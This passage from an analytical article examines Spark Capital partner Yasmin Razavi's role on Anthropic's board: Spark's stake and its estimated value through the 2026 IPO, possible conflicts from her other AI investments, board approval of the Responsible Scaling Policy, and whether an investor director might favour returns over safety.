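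A prospectus usually lists a fund's shares under a director's name if she shares the power to vote or sell them, often with a note that she disclaims ownership beyond her share of the profits. A large shareholding listed for Razavi could therefore be Spark's stake. She could have much to gain even if the figure were small, because partners in venture firms normally receive part of the profit on successful investments. Razavi's share of that profit is not public.

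### What Spark's stake is worth

Published estimates of Spark's stake rose quickly in 2026. The October figure comes from *Aposta de US$ 75 milhões na Anthropic já vale US$ 7 bilhões* (Rockweew, 2026), a Brazilian summary of a Bloomberg analysis that used PitchBook data.

| Date | Spark's stake | Valuation of Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $75 million invested | $5 billion | Forbes |
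| May 2026 | $3 billion | $380 billion | Forbes |
| October 2026 | $7 billion | $965 billion | Rockweew |

The two 2026 figures are consistent with Spark holding a constant number of shares. KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list, reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H at the $965 billion valuation. The shares that existed before that round were therefore worth $900 billion, about 2.4 times the earlier $380 billion, so a $3 billion stake would have grown to about $7.1 billion. Spark's percentage stake has shrunk, however, from about 1.6% when it invested $75 million at the likely 2023 valuation of $4.55 billion to about 0.7% in October, when the stake was worth $7 billion.

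A published value for Spark's stake after the listing is unconfirmed, but it can be roughly estimated. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic ends its first week worth $1.6tn as VCs count $25bn stakes*, bases the $1.6 trillion valuation on a share price of $88.91 and includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. This implies about 18 billion shares, of which about 1.4 billion were new. At the offering price of $83, the older shares were worth about $1.38 trillion, 43% more than the Series H valuation. Spark's $7 billion stake would have grown to about $10 billion if it had sold nothing.

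The real figure could be higher. The October analysis valued Menlo Ventures' stake at $14 billion. A month later Dina, citing CNBC, put it at about $25 billion at the offering price. That increase is far larger than 43%, so the October analysis probably missed some of Menlo's shares and may have missed some of Spark's.

Even at $10 billion, Spark's holding in Anthropic would be worth more than the $8.7 billion of committed capital that Spark reported for the whole firm in early 2026. At that value, a 10% change in Anthropic's share price would change the value of the holding by about $1 billion.

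### Did Spark sell shares?

Spark did not sell in the public offering. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the offering consisted of 980,000,000 shares, of which Anthropic sold 956,351,354. Existing holders sold the other 23,648,646. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders sold about 3.38 million shares, which accounts for the existing holders' sales.

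The match seems exact. A week before the listing, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO is reportedly oversubscribed as founders sell $1.75bn* that the seven founders planned to sell $1.75 billion of shares, or $250 million each. At $74 a share, the middle of the price range Vonk gives, $250 million is 3,378,378 shares, and seven times that is 23,648,646. The underwriters later took another 147 million shares, but those came from Anthropic.

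It is unconfirmed whether Spark sold any shares privately before the listing or has sold any on the market since. Press valuations of its stake don't resolve this, because they may be based on Spark's original purchase multiplied by the latest price. Future sales should be easier to see, because directors of US listed companies generally have two business days to report trades in their company's stock, including trades by a fund whose profits they share.

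### Her other AI investments

A first-person directory profile of Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, lists investments she has led. They include MatX, which designs chips for large AI models; Pika, which makes video-generation software; Ada, which sells AI customer service; and Qdrant, which makes databases for AI applications. The directory is a weak source, and leading an investment doesn't prove that she joined the company's board. Her reported board seats at MatX and Pika are unconfirmed, as is any disclosure or allegation of a conflict of interest.

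MatX has the clearest potential for a conflict of interest, because Anthropic spends so much on computing. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic considered buying MatX's chips, Razavi would have an interest in both the buyer and the seller, and the usual remedy would be for her to disclose it and leave the decision to others. A subtler conflict could arise when the board discussed rival chip suppliers' plans, since that information would be valuable to MatX.

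Pika's business overlaps less with Anthropic's, because Claude works mainly with text and code. If the two companies competed substantially, US antitrust law could prevent Razavi from serving on both boards. The prospectus must describe any transaction above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest, so a large purchase from MatX in recent years would probably have to appear there.

### Safety decisions that reach the board

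The board's clearest role in safety concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards as models become more powerful. When Anthropic introduced the policy in September 2023, it said the board had approved it and would have to approve later changes, after consulting the Trust. The October 2024 revision kept that requirement and left decisions about whether individual models were safe to release mainly to the chief executive and a designated safety officer, who were to inform the board and the Trust.

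Razavi was a director when the board approved both versions. How she voted is unconfirmed and can't be inferred from the result, because the other three directors serving in October 2024 could have passed the revision without her.

A transfer of one of Anthropic's more capable models could also come before the board. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the Trust can try to stop the transfer through the directors it elects.

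Razavi shares legal responsibility for the decision to list Anthropic on the stock market. Under US law, directors can be liable to investors for material misstatements in a registration statement, including any about safety, and their main defense is that they made a reasonable investigation. Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's filing for mentioning existential risk only briefly and for playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company and its whole board, including directors chosen by the Trust, produced the filing, so this criticism is not evidence of Razavi's own views.

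### Would an investor director favor returns over caution?

One reason for worry is that Spark gains if Anthropic grows quickly but can lose no more than its investment if an AI system seriously harms the public. Venture funds are also built to tolerate failure. A fund that owns 20 to 25 companies can lose its money on several of them if another grows ninetyfold in value, so it may be sensible for the fund to take a gamble that would be reckless for society. This is the externality problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for creating the Trust. Kahn expects the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's governance, and an investor on the board could add to it.

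However, Spark now has around $10 billion at stake in a single company, up from the $75 million it originally risked in 2023. A serious accident, or a scandal over ignored warnings, could destroy much of that. This gives Spark a much stronger interest in caution than it had before, at least about dangers that would hurt Anthropic's share price. It has less financial reason to worry about harm to outsiders that doesn't affect the company, or about risks that would arise after it expects to sell.

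Razavi's known record doesn't show her pushing for speed. The board adopted the scaling policy within four months of the announcement that she had joined, which is some evidence that an investor on the board wouldn't block formal limits. But Anthropic was already committed to safety as a selling point, and an investor could support the policy for commercial reasons. The company's rapid growth is also weak evidence that she pushed for speed, because the founders wanted growth too and had more power to pursue it.

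Others might welcome the scrutiny an investor director can bring. Razavi is neither a founder nor an employee, and she has reason to ask how the company spends its money and whether its forecasts are realistic. Spark Capital writes that she "doesn't make gut-based decisions" and studies a company's data and market in detail. Spark is promoting its own partner, but the two memos she wrote before the investment suggest that the description has some basis. Her potential liability for the prospectus gives her another reason to check what management says.

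Her independence from the founders has limits. Venture investors depend on a good reputation among entrepreneurs, and a public quarrel with the founders of such a successful company could lose Spark future deals. The founders also control her re-election. Daniela Amodei spoke to Forbes for its admiring profile, which suggests she and Razavi are on friendly terms. A friendly director can still ask hard questions in private, but outsiders cannot know whether Razavi does.

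Razavi owes the same duties as every other director, but KSL writes that Spark "gained board representation" through her, and Spark's interests differ in part from those of later investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing PitchBook, counts more than 400 venture investors in Anthropic, and they bought at very different prices. If the shares fell to half the offering price, the public buyers would lose half their money and the Series H investors more than a quarter, while Spark would still have roughly 65 times what it paid. Spark can therefore tolerate risks that later investors cannot, and it could sell at a price that would mean large losses for them. Razavi's interests probably match theirs more closely on honest accounts and fair treatment of stockholders than on how much risk the company should take.

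The worry about returns has firmer evidence, because Spark's financial interest is large and well documented, while the argument for scrutiny relies mostly on what a careful investor would be expected to do. But that interest doesn't prove how Razavi has acted as a director. Board minutes would be better evidence, and they could become public through litigation, since Delaware law allows stockholders with a proper purpose to ask to inspect them.
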